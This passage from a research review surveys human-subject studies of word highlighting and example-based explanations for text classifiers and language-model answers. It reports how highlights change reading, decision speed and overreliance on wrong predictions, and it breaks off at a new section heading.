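| Highlights | Correct guesses, ordinary | Correct guesses, contrastive | Rated useful, ordinary | Rated useful, contrastive |
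|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | 64.0% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Deleting words | 63.1% | 64.6% | 46.5% | 64.9% |

Without highlights, participants were right 61.4% of the time. Naming the alternative raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, but the evidence for any gain is weak (p = 0.050). For the deletion method, the share of highlights that participants found useful rose by 18 points, far more than their accuracy did. The published figures also conflict on where the gain came from. The raw averages show it in cases where GPT-2 was wrong, but the statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and word pairs, shows it where GPT-2 was right.

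*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) later found a similar gap between people's impressions and their accuracy with a different kind of explanation, written text that did not name an alternative answer. In the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers with and without these explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

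*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter. It cites an earlier study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding compared with plain "why" explanations, but did help them assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

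These experiments all measured how well people understand or predict a system, not whether a contrastive explanation helps someone decide if a text classifier's label is right.

### Classes recognised by missing words

Even if an interface names the second most likely class, highlighting can't show that the decision depended on a missing word. A linear classifier might choose teacher over professor mainly because "PhD" is missing. The count x_i for "PhD" is then zero, so the word contributes nothing to either score and there is nothing in the text to highlight. The derivative for "PhD" still exists, so an interface could list it next to the text as a word that would have made professor more likely.

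*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) studied what highlights show in this situation, using generated ten-word sentences in two classes. In the first version, sentences in one class always contained "John" and those in the other always contained "James". In the second version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" identified the second class.

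Researchers trained 200 copies of a RoBERTa model for each task, differing only in random choices such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer. They selected 100 equally accurate copies and used relevance propagation to explain their predictions on texts that all 100 classified the same way. To measure stability, they correlated each copy's word scores with the average scores of the other copies.

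When both classes had a name, the highlights were almost identical across copies, and nearly all the relevance fell on the name. For the class without a name, the correlation dropped to about 0.7. The scores were flatter, and the highest tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the random word. Those words had nothing to do with the correct answer, but a reader who saw only one copy's highlights could not know that. A correlation of 0.7 is far from random, so a highlight can be fairly stable and still fall on irrelevant words.

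This instability comes from differences between the models, not from sampling noise as in LIME, because the explanation method here is deterministic. If a company retrains its classifier, some highlights may change even on texts where the prediction stays the same.

Loncour and colleagues also looked at real texts, where highlights were more stable for models that separated astrophysics from number theory abstracts than for models that separated news reports from opinion pieces. They suggest this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language. Within the news task, one class had more stable highlights than the other.

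Among the BIOS professions, physician is the most likely to have this problem. A biography may suggest "physician" partly because it mentions medicine without "surgery" or "dental". Eberle and colleagues found that model highlights matched the words chosen by human annotators much less well for physicians, whose biographies often lack keywords, than for the other medical professions.

### Keywords for a whole class

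A list of words typical of each class could help people notice some of the words missing from a text. Someone checking the label "surgeon" could see that "surgery" is on the list but not in the biography. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to extract such lists from a neural classifier. The study used web pages in eight classes, including opinion, how-to and interactive discussion.

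1. Split the texts at random into training and validation sets, and train the classifier.
2. Score the words in each correctly classified validation text, and keep the 20 highest-scoring words.
3. Average each word's scores within each class.
4. Repeat the process 100 times, and discard words selected in 60% of the runs or fewer, along with words that occur in five texts or fewer.

The last step deals with instability between training runs. The remaining keywords mostly make sense, such as "recipe" and "tips" for how-to pages. On average, 82 of a class's top 100 keywords appeared on no other class's list. The method produced no stable keywords for "spoken", a small class that the classifiers recognised poorly.

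Stable keywords can still be unhelpful for comparing classes. "Faq" was among the strongest words for both interactive discussion and informational description, so finding it in a text does little to distinguish them. The highest-ranked word for opinion was "psalms", which was selected in 94% of the runs but is absent from most opinion pieces.

Comparing a class with only one reference class can give the wrong impression of a feature's effect. Zhang and colleagues modelled the outcomes of births in the United States in 2011, with survival and 11 categories of death as the classes. In the usual display, which measures every cause of death against survival, low birthweight appeared to raise the risk of almost all of them. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the curves to follow each outcome's actual probability,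 the risk of accidental death was lower for the smallest babies. Low birthweight made accidental death more likely relative to survival, but it raised the probability of other causes of death much more. In the same way, a word can count more towards professor than teacher and still make professor less likely, if it counts even more towards psychologist.

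## How highlighting changes reading

People notice a coloured word before they form an opinion of the prediction. The colour can change which parts of the text they read, and details of its appearance can change how much they think the word mattered to the model.

### Where readers look

An eye tracker records fixations, the short pauses in which the eye takes in a word or two. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2007 experiment in which about half of all fixations fell on highlighted areas. Highlights drew attention whether or not the words were important. In a 2017 experiment, readers also looked at important words that had no highlights, and highlighting had no significant effect on what they remembered.

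In their own experiment, Huth and colleagues gave 12 people short texts about animals and then asked about one fact from each. Some texts had about half the facts highlighted, some had small icons next to those facts instead, and some were plain. People took 50 to 55 seconds to read each version and answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly, with no significant differences between versions. They felt significantly more rushed with highlights, although there was no time limit, but most still preferred marked text. An experiment with 12 readers can only detect large effects, so any effect of highlights on speed or memory may have been too small to detect.

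The effect of colour seems to depend on how carefully people read. In *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, people spent the same time on linked and unlinked words when reading for comprehension, but their fixations on unlinked words were significantly shorter when they skimmed. In the first experiment, skimmers also skipped unlinked words more often, but the second did not replicate this. *Blue hypertext is a good design decision* found no reliable effect of colour on skipping when people read single sentences closely.

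People who check many predictions have good reason to skim. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, an eye-tracking study published in 2025, medical students read case descriptions at 202 words a minute for comprehension and 471 when skimming, and they made fewer than half as many fixations when they skimmed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that, even without highlights, annotators choosing the better of two responses often decided before reaching the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

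Some ways of marking text draw the eye more than others. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) compared highlighted keywords with a design that prints less important text in grey. People looked more often at the emphasised words with both designs, but the increase was 57% larger for highlighted keywords. The grey design can also replace reading. A legal expert interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading".

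It is less clear whether marks in a text disrupt reading. In *Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading*, Hu, Stokes and colleagues (2026) tracked six people's eye movements as they read passages with and without small graphics. With the graphics, vertical eye movements, a possible sign of re-reading, were more frequent for three people and less frequent for the other three.

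### Faster decisions without better accuracy

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested how good highlights have to be to help people classify texts. Crowdworkers answered one of three questions: whether a research abstract described a study of people over 60, whether one described a study of technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The workers saw no predicted class, so the experiment isolates the effect of highlights better than studies that show both highlights and predictions.

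Most of the highlights came from other crowdworkers, who had marked the passages that supported their own answers. Two researchers then graded each one as good, suboptimal, neutral or bad, where "bad" meant that it could lead someone to the wrong answer. They counted the first two grades as useful. Each of the 1,337 workers in the main experiment saw one of six versions:

- no highlights
- useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents, and useless ones on the rest
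- all the highlights for a document combined, with darker colour where more people had marked the same word

| Question | Median accuracy, no highlights | Median accuracy, all useful | Median time, no highlights | Median time, fastest version with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over 60 | 67% | 78% | 12.8 s | 12.4 s (combined) |
| Social technology | 67% | 67% | 32.5 s | 18.5 s (0% useful) |
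| Book review | 94% | 94% | 15.6 s | 9.5 s (100% useful) |

Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy on any question. Even the 11-point difference in the first row could be due to chance. The highlights did save time on the second and third questions. The first question was already quick to answer, probably because workers could look for an age or the phrase "older adults" without highlights.

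Poor highlights reduced accuracy. On the book question, workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the reviews did significantly worse than every other group. On the social technology question, the only significant difference was between the groups with 100% and 0% useful highlights. When Ramírez and colleagues pooled the judgements on that question, the F1 score for documents with bad highlights was 0.18 in the 33% group and 0.55 in the 66% group. The score without highlights was 0.72, but it covers all the documents, which may have been easier on average.

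The fastest group on the social technology question saw only useless highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and looked elsewhere in the text. That would explain why the highlights didn't slow them down, but not why they were 43% faster than people without highlights.

In a second experiment, with long abstracts and more work per person, 83% of the highlights were useful. Highlights cut the median decision time by 44% (from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds) when each page held more abstracts, and by 34% when there were more pages. Median accuracy was 67% in every group. With more abstracts per page, 41% of workers who were offered highlights went on to do the task, compared with 23% of those who were not. The workers who did the task without highlights may have been more committed, which could have hidden a gain in accuracy from highlighting.

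Ramírez and colleagues also tried highlights from three language-processing systems of the time. Only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the system and the question, and they did not improve accuracy either. One system, built to find the answer to a question in a text, marked a passage even when the text contained no answer, so an abstract unrelated to social technology could still get a highlight that seemed to connect it to the topic.

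### What people did with highlighted sentences

Ramírez and colleagues measured workers' times and answers but did not interview them. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) measured times and answers and also interviewed the 30 participants, who had or were studying for a graduate degree. Each person judged 24 medical abstracts that a linear classifier had assigned to topics such as mortality or surgery. Half of the predictions were wrong, but the participants did not know this. For 12 of the abstracts, they also saw the classifier's confidence and could switch on sentence highlights.

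To colour a sentence, the system ran the classifier on it as if it were a whole abstract. If P is the resulting probability of the predicted topic, the strength of the colour is:

max(0, (P − 0.5) / 0.5)

A sentence with a probability of 90% gets a highlight strength of 0.8. Sentences at 50% and 10% both get zero, although the classifier treats the 10% sentence as strong evidence against the topic. The highlighting therefore didn't help participants find reasons to reject a prediction. An introductory video also told them that unhighlighted sentences contained no evidence, which gave them some reason to skip those sentences.

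| | Without the features | With the features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Right predictions accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 48% | 46% |
| Time per abstract | 105 s | 120 s |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |

The figures for wrong predictions can be calculated from the other published rates. None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but people were significantly slower and more confident when they saw the highlights and the confidence value. These two features always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show which of them had these effects.

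The interviews suggest why these decisions were slower, even though highlights saved time in the crowdsourcing experiments. Of the 30 people, 23 used the highlights to double-check a decision they had already made, and some spent time working out whether to trust them. Crowdworkers paid by the item had more reason to use highlights as a shortcut.

Sixteen people said the highlights affected how they read. Some read the highlighted sentences first, some spent more time on them, and some read nothing else. Others preferred to read with the highlights off. The confidence value also affected reading, because people expected abstracts with high values to need less effort. Several people used the highlights to learn about unfamiliar topics. One noticed that "plasma" kept appearing in highlighted sentences about hematology and began to treat it as a sign of that topic. These are self-reports, and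 they don't show how often each strategy led to a correct decision.

The interviews also covered cases where some people accepted a wrong topic because its keywords appeared in highlighted sentences, without noticing that those sentences were about future research and not the study itself. They had made the same mistake without highlights. The classifier only counted words, so it could not make the distinction either.

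### Highlights in a language model's answer

More recent work has tested highlights on text that language models write. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat a question with tags around its key facts, then write out their reasoning with tags around the same facts. The models chose what to tag as they wrote. The interface showed the tags as colours, so readers could trace each fact in the answer back to the question.

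In the user study, 63 students each checked 10 answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw highlights and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Accuracy on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

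Highlights made people faster and better at recognising right answers, but people also accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as rejected if someone ran out of time. The group without highlights was slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would raise its score on wrong answers and lower it on right ones. Results also varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points.

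Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy overall, because models are usually right. If M is the share of right answers, and H_c and H_i are people's accuracy on right and wrong ones, overall accuracy is:

P = M · H_c + (1 − M) · H_i

With the figures above, highlights raise P if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right on 90 of 100 answers, people would judge about 81 or 82 answers correctly with highlights and 78 without, but they would accept 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers instead of 2.8. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 correctly. Highlights make checking less effective at catching errors, even when they raise P.

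### What people miss when they scan the colours

People accepted one wrong answer to a question about how many field goals a kicker had made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned kicks of 46 and 19 yards and, after another touchdown, a game-ending kick of 37 yards. The model did not highlight the last kick and answered "two". This answer matched the highlighted facts, so a reader had to read the unhighlighted part of the passage to notice the third kick.

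The same problem affects highlights on a classifier's prediction. A biography might say "She has never worked at a university." If "never" is about equally common in every profession's biographies, a linear classifier gives it a weight close to zero. The classifier still counts "university" in favour of professor, so an explanation based on its weights highlights "university" but not "never". LIME would do the same, because deleting "never" hardly changes the output.

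If a model handles negation, deleting "never" would change its output, so LIME would probably highlight the word. But such a model is also less likely to misclassify the text. Faithful highlights therefore tend to leave out a negation when the model has ignored it, which is when the reader most needs to see it.

Such highlights also leave out words that qualify a statement. In Dana Reed's biography, for example, they omit "studied", which places the university in her past. The distinguishing word "school" is missing for a different reason. Its weight for professor is only −0.3, and the display shows only the three strongest words. Showing more words would reveal "school" but not "never", which has almost no weight for any class.

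Highlighting whole sentences makes a negation or qualifier easier to see because it falls inside the coloured area. People can still miss it, as did the participants who overlooked "future research". Qu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of toxic online comments, in which people often made mistakes because they ignored text without highlights.

### How important a coloured word looks

Readers who look at every highlight can still misjudge what the colours mean. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences in which each word had a shade of red. They asked the workers to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so a word's colour had no systematic connection with its length or meaning. A statistical model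 then separated the effect of colour from those of other properties.

| Property | Effect on rated importance |
|---|---|
| Word length | Rises up to about eight letters, then falls |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences |
| Emotional tone of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Higher if other words are paler |
| Position in the experiment | Higher for sentences shown later |

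Colour affected the ratings far more than anything else. On the statistical model's continuous scale, going from no colour to full colour moves a word by more than ten units, while each property in the table moves it by roughly one unit or less. The properties in the table could change which of two similarly coloured words looks more important, but they would rarely make a pale word look more important than a dark one. For example, "PhD" would probably seem slightly less important than an eight-letter word of the same shade.

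Longer words may look more important because they have a larger coloured area. The effect of emotional tone suggests that people's ratings partly reflected which words they themselves would use to judge the review. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter. People may therefore discount highlights that reveal a model's reliance on senseless features, which would make that reliance harder to detect.

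Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and sentences for a fact-checking task. The effects of word length, sentence length and position in the experiment appeared again, but the effect of colour rank did not. Capital letters also had an effect in German, adding 1.9 units for a word entirely in capitals and 0.4 for one with an initial capital.

A third study, with 60 people, used scores from a real sentiment model and tested two corrections. One adjusted the shades to cancel the expected bias, making a word paler if people were likely to overrate it. The other replaced the colours with bars of equal width. The bars removed the effect of word length, but not the effect of colour rank. The adjusted colours removed the drift during the experiment but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Neither correction fixed most of the other effects.

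A word's neighbours also affect how important it looks. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings from 100 crowdworkers on sentences from Wikipedia. When two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. When neighbouring words were unrelated, a word looked less important beside a more strongly coloured one. These effects were statistically detectable but very small compared with the effect of the word's own colour.

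Those results come from 64 people who saw random shades. The other 36 saw scores from a Shapley method, and for them the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. The direction of influence may therefore depend on how the scores of neighbouring words are related. If the pattern for random shades holds for "high school", a moderately coloured "school" next to an uncoloured "high" would look less important than its score implies. Neither study asked people whether a prediction was right, so we do not know how often such misreadings change a decision.

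## From highlighted words to accepting or rejecting a prediction

After reading a text and its highlights, a person still has to decide whether the predicted class is right. Chen, Liao and colleagues studied this step by asking people to think aloud as they decided. Half the participants guessed professions from biographies, and the other half guessed from census profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. With the biographies, people decided more accurately when they saw two similar examples than when they saw highlights, mainly because they gave up fewer right answers.

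### The same biographies, judged twice

The researchers chose 26 people from 237 who signed up and assigned 13 to each task. The biography group picked from the same five professions as the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, with a bag of words as its input. It classified 75.4% of held-out biographies correctly.

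1. Participants practised on five biographies and learned the true profession after each one.
2. They judged 16 more without the model and without feedback.
3. They judged the same 16 again in a different order, now with the model's predictions, and thought aloud. Eight predictions came with highlights and eight with examples.
4. They answered questions about their strategies and preferences.

Because participants had already answered alone, the researchers could see whether they kept, corrected or abandoned their earlier answers. Participants often didn't notice that the biographies were repeats, or couldn't immediately recall their earlier answers.

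The model was wrong on six of the 16 biographies, three in each set of eight, so its accuracy was 62.5%. The researchers deliberately included more errors than the model normally makes. They did this instead of training a worse model, because a worse model's errors and explanations would have been less realistic.

LIME highlighted the ten words with the largest coefficients, using red for words that supported the prediction and blue for words that supported other professions. The examples were the two training biographies with the most similar word counts, each shown with its true profession and the model's prediction. In the instructions, the model predicted "teacher" for someone who taught yoga classes. The examples were biographies of a yoga teacher and of a psychologist who used yoga with people who had eating disorders, and the model had classified both correctly. A person who always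 copied the true profession of the closest example would have scored only 60%.

### Grounds for rejecting a prediction

Chen, Liao and colleagues use "intuition" to mean the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision. They found three kinds of intuition in what participants said, and each could lead someone to reject a prediction, rightly or wrongly.

| Intuition about | Reason to reject the prediction |
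|---|---|
| The answer | The text strongly suggests another profession |
| Features | The explanation relies on a poor clue or misses a good one |
| The model's limits | The model seems unreliable on this kind of text |

People sometimes formed an impression of the answer before they looked at the explanation. One participant thought a biography sounded medical and not like a professor's, then read the examples to check. People with a strong impression tended to discount predictions that contradicted it. They quickly accepted predictions that agreed with it, sometimes without looking at the explanation. People with a weak impression searched the explanation for signs of an error, and tended to accept the prediction if they found none or could not make sense of what they saw. This does little to protect an unsure reader from a wrong prediction, which can come with sensible highlights, as it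 did for Dana Reed.

Participants' intuitions about features often concerned how words combine. The participant who rejected "professor" because of "adjunct" was reading about an "adjunct clinical lecturer", and objected that the model had picked up "university" instead. Other participants relied on clues that no single word captures, such as the type of art journal someone wrote for, or the style and format of the biography. LIME colours words one at a time, so it could not show them whether the model had used similar clues. Some participants said afterwards that they would have preferred explanations that used phrases and broader features.

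Participants' intuition about the model's limits came partly from general knowledge of machine learning. Some discounted predictions when gender had a high weight, and others doubted that a model could handle biographies in an unusual format. The examples provided more specific evidence by showing where the model had been wrong about similar biographies.

The researchers could not measure how much each kind of intuition contributed to people's decisions, because people often mentioned several kinds and may not have decided for the reasons they gave.

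### Changing the meaning of the label

The participant who noticed "adjunct" later used the same kind of knowledge to accept a prediction. The model had predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words, which could have raised doubt. The participant decided that it "could be medical professor" and accepted both the explanation and the prediction.

This is reasonable, since some professors teach medicine. Another biography described a vice president of the American Society of Retina Specialists who received grants for clinical trials, and the model again predicted "professor". Because a BIOS label depends on the job title in the biography's opening sentence, such a person could be labeled a professor or a physician. But once a reader reads "professor" as "medical professor", medical highlights no longer count against the prediction.

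Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose that 90% of physicians' biographies contain medical words, that 10% of professors' do, and that the two professions are equally likely beforehand. If a biography contains medical words, the probability of professor is:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90) = 10%

A reader who pictures a medical professor may feel that the words fit the label perfectly, and in effect replace the first 0.10 with 1:

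1 / (1 + 0.90) = 53%

The reader has forgotten that only a small share of professors are medical professors. If that share is 10%, the better fit must be multiplied by 0.10, which brings the probability back to 10%.

### Right answers gained and lost

Participants identified 60.0% of the professions correctly on their own, 64.4% with highlights and 71.2% with examples, while the model identified 62.5%. People with examples therefore achieved complementary performance, meaning they were more accurate than either people or the model alone. People with highlights were also slightly more accurate than either alone, but their gain over people working alone was far from significant (p = 0.51).

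The published counts show where the gains and losses occurred.

| Model | Person's first answer | Right with highlights | Right with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 4 of 19 (21.1%) |
| Right | Right | 45 of 47 (95.7%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |

With highlights, people corrected 15 wrong answers but abandoned 12 right ones, for a net gain of three in 104 decisions. With examples, they corrected 18 and abandoned five, for a net gain of 13. Most of the difference comes from people abandoning fewer right answers.

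Highlights did better than examples only when the model was right and the person had been wrong. This fits the rest of the table, where people shown highlights moved towards the model more readily, whether or not it was right. On the biographies where the model was wrong, their accuracy fell from 44% to 23%, while the accuracy of people shown examples hardly changed, from 51% to 49%.

### Ten cases of giving up a right answer

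In ten of the 17 cases in the first row, people with highlights dropped a right answer and went along with the model's wrong one. Chen, Liao and colleagues went through what they had said:

- In three cases, people acknowledged that they had only a weak idea of the profession.
- In three cases, they agreed with the explanation.
- In four cases, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but accepted the prediction anyway.

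The last four are the most surprising, because these people had found a fault in the explanation and had previously chosen the right profession without help. They may have thought the highlighting was bad but the model was still probably right. Advice to look for flaws in the highlights would not have helped them, since they had already found some.

The income task had eight comparable cases, none of this kind. In five, people had a weak idea of the answer, and in the other three they agreed with the explanation but looked at only some of the features. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that disagreement with an explanation may have influenced decisions about biographies slightly less.

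Disagreement can also lead people away from a right answer. Twice, someone who saw highlights abandoned a right answer that matched the model's prediction. Across both tasks, this happened mainly because people objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature, and it never happened with examples.

The researchers concluded that highlights disrupt people's own judgement. One participant said the highlighting made them "think less", even when the coloured words were uninformative. Another described their approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. The examples were separate from the biography, so people could read the biography first and ignore the examples if they were already sure.

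### Why similar examples helped

The examples showed people where the model had made mistakes before. A bag-of-words model treats biographies with similar counts of each word similarly, so if it misclassifies one, it is more likely to misclassify the other. The counts for the biography task show how informative these earlier mistakes were.

| Model's predictions for the two examples | Model right on the new biography | Person right when the model was wrong |
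|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44 of 60 (73%) | 6 of 16 |
| One right, one wrong | 21 of 34 (62%) | 4 of 13 |
| Both wrong | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Whenever the model was wrong about both examples, it was also wrong about the new biography, and people nearly always answered correctly. Knowing that the model was wrong about only one example was almost no help, because the model was then right about as often as it was overall. People then had to work out which of the two examples was more like the new biography.

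When the model was wrong, nearly half of people's 19 right answers came from the ten cases with two wrong examples. In the other 29 cases where the model was wrong, people were right 34% of the time, which is closer to the 23% with highlights.

The highlights also showed when the evidence for a prediction was weak, because the red and blue words then roughly balanced. Chen, Liao and colleagues flagged predictions where the difference between the total positive and total negative weights fell below the 25th percentile. In the biography task, 21 of the 31 flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 18 of the other 73. But people answered correctly in only five of the 21 flagged errors and four of the 18 others, so the signal didn't help them. To use it, they would have had to add up shades of colour by eye, whereas the examples stated the model's mistakes in words.

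Examples also taught people new words that distinguish occupations. One participant noticed that the biography and both examples mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. The model had predicted "teacher", but both examples were about professors, so the participant correctly rejected the prediction. Another participant was leaning towards "psychologist" until an example mentioned the same organisation as the biography. The example suggested that the organisation was a book club connected with teaching, so the participant switched to "teacher". A highlight on the organisation's name would have shown that it mattered to the model, but not what kind of organisation it was.

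Some participants preferred the type of explanation that helped them less. Across both tasks, 11 preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations made more accurate decisions with examples. Participants liked highlights because they were easier to take in and sped up reading.

### Other ways of choosing examples

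Examples can help less when they don't reveal the model's past errors. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who showed only examples that the model had classified correctly and found no advantage over feature-based explanations.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with suggestions from a model that was right on seven. One group saw only the suggestions. The others also saw highlighted regions, two similar photographs, or two similar photographs with highlighted regions. Participants saw neither the true labels of the similar photographs nor the model's predictions for them.

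| Help | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 88.8% | 41.1% |
| Highlights | 83.7% | 33.1% |
| Examples | 79.3% | 49.0% |
| Examples with highlights | 72.7% | 50.4% |

Here the examples had the same effect as highlights in the biography task. People followed the model more, and the two groups with examples kept significantly fewer right answers than the group with suggestions only. The difference from the group with highlights alone was not significant. A similar photograph without a label can easily look like confirmation, because people can't tell whether the model misclassified that one too.

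The missing labels may not be the only reason for the different result. Casolin and colleagues used photographs instead of text, and their participants did not think aloud. The researchers suggest that people may not engage enough with examples to benefit from them unless a task makes them think harder.

Examples typical of the predicted class can help people spot an error, even if none of them show past mistakes. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested this with 98 people, using images of digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants did not know. Everyone judged the model's predictions using three images of the predicted digit. One group saw the images most similar to the one being classified, and the other saw images closer to the digit's typical form.

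On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.83 when shown the most similar images and 2.49 when shown the typical ones. Their ratings of right predictions were almost identical, at 4.35 and 4.33. If a badly written digit resembles the wrong class, its closest neighbours in that class may be badly written too, which hides the mismatch. Similarly, a typical biography of a professor might show how little Dana Reed's resembles one, while the professor's biography closest to hers might also describe school teaching. But a typical text is harder to define than a typical digit, which Ford and Keane made by taking the median of each pixel.

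### How much weight the figures can bear

The biography task had only 13 participants. All knew at least the basics of machine learning, and six considered themselves experts, so they may have been quicker than most people to recognise two wrong examples as a warning.

Chen, Liao and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory and advise readers to focus on the trends. They tested each explanation against unaided decisions but did not test highlights against examples. The gain from examples was significant for biographies (p = 0.04), and so was the loss of accuracy from highlights when the model was wrong (p < 0.01). But the contrast between 41.2% and 75.0% is based on 37 decisions. If four more people had kept their right answers with highlights, the 41.2% would have been 65%.

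As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, no group saw predictions without an explanation, so some of the overreliance may have come from the predicted label rather than the highlights.

Participants judged each biography without the model's help, then judged it again with help while thinking aloud. The comparison between the two decisions therefore also includes the effects of talking and of seeing the biography a second time. Talking may lead people to think more carefully than they would in ordinary work. This could favour examples in particular, since they take more effort to use.

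The high share of errors also matters for complementary performance. With examples, people were right on 84.6% of the biographies that the model classified correctly and 48.7% of those it got wrong. If those rates stayed the same while the model was right 75.4% of the time, as it was on held-out biographies, their accuracy would be:

0.754 × 84.6% + 0.246 × 48.7% = 75.8%

This is almost the same as the model's own accuracy. The corresponding figure for highlights is 73.0%. Examples would still lead to higher accuracy than highlights, but people and the model together would be barely more accurate than the model alone.

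Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, reconstructed both tasks and gave them to 14 language models instead of people. On the biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could hardly improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main analysis. This result cannot confirm or refute the findings about people, but it suggests that current models would avoid many of the errors that participants had to catch in 2023.

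### The model's rule and the right rule

Highlights show readers something about the model's rule, but readers need to know the right rule to recognise an error. Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate their proof of this with an alien who knows no human language. The alien can learn from a highlight on "basketball" that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category, but not whether the text is really about sport.

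People can use their knowledge to judge an explanation's relevance, meaning whether the model used the right information, or its mechanism, meaning whether that information points towards the predicted class. In Dana Reed's biography, "university" passes both tests, although the prediction is wrong.

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the role of this knowledge by asking 242 people to use two features, age and education, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up the model's predictions and highlights. One group saw the names of the features, while the other saw only "feature A" and "feature B". The group that saw the names agreed with 54.3% of the predictions, compared with 70.6% for the other group, which had no basis for judging the explanations.

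Of the people who saw the names, 70 expected income to rise with both education and age, and education to matter more. Their agreement depended on both the prediction and the highlight.

| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As education suggests | Education | 90.7% |
| As education suggests | Age | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.0% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.1% |

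In the second row, for example, the model might predict a high income for a young person with a master's degree and highlight their age as the reason. People agreed with the model seven points less often than when it highlighted education, although the prediction was the same, so they did take the explanation into account. But agreement fell by more than 58 points when the prediction itself contradicted their expectations, so what they already believed about the answer mattered far more. The experiment measured only whether people agreed, not whether they were right to.

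How much an explanation can add also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies to estimate how much explanations could add to people's own judgement. LIME highlights and similar examples both had moderate potential to help people detect deceptive texts, which people do badly. Nearly all the explanations had almost no potential to help with classifying sentiment, because people already do it well.

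Unlike highlights, the two labelled examples in the biography study contain information about the right rule as well as the model's. A highlight on "university" shows that the model associates the word with professors, while a similar biography that mentions a university and has the true label "teacher" shows that the word can also appear in teachers' biographies. The proof covers only explanations drawn from the model, so it does not rule out a benefit from examples with true labels.

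This could make examples especially useful to people who know little about a task. Across both tasks, the five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. Some of that gain is probably due to chance, since people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway.

Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest that highlights also include how often the model has been right when a particular word was important. For Dana Reed, an interface could state the model's accuracy on past biographies in which "university" had a large weight. A low figure would give the reader a reason to doubt the prediction even though the word looks sensible.

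## When a useful word looks senseless and a sensible word misleads

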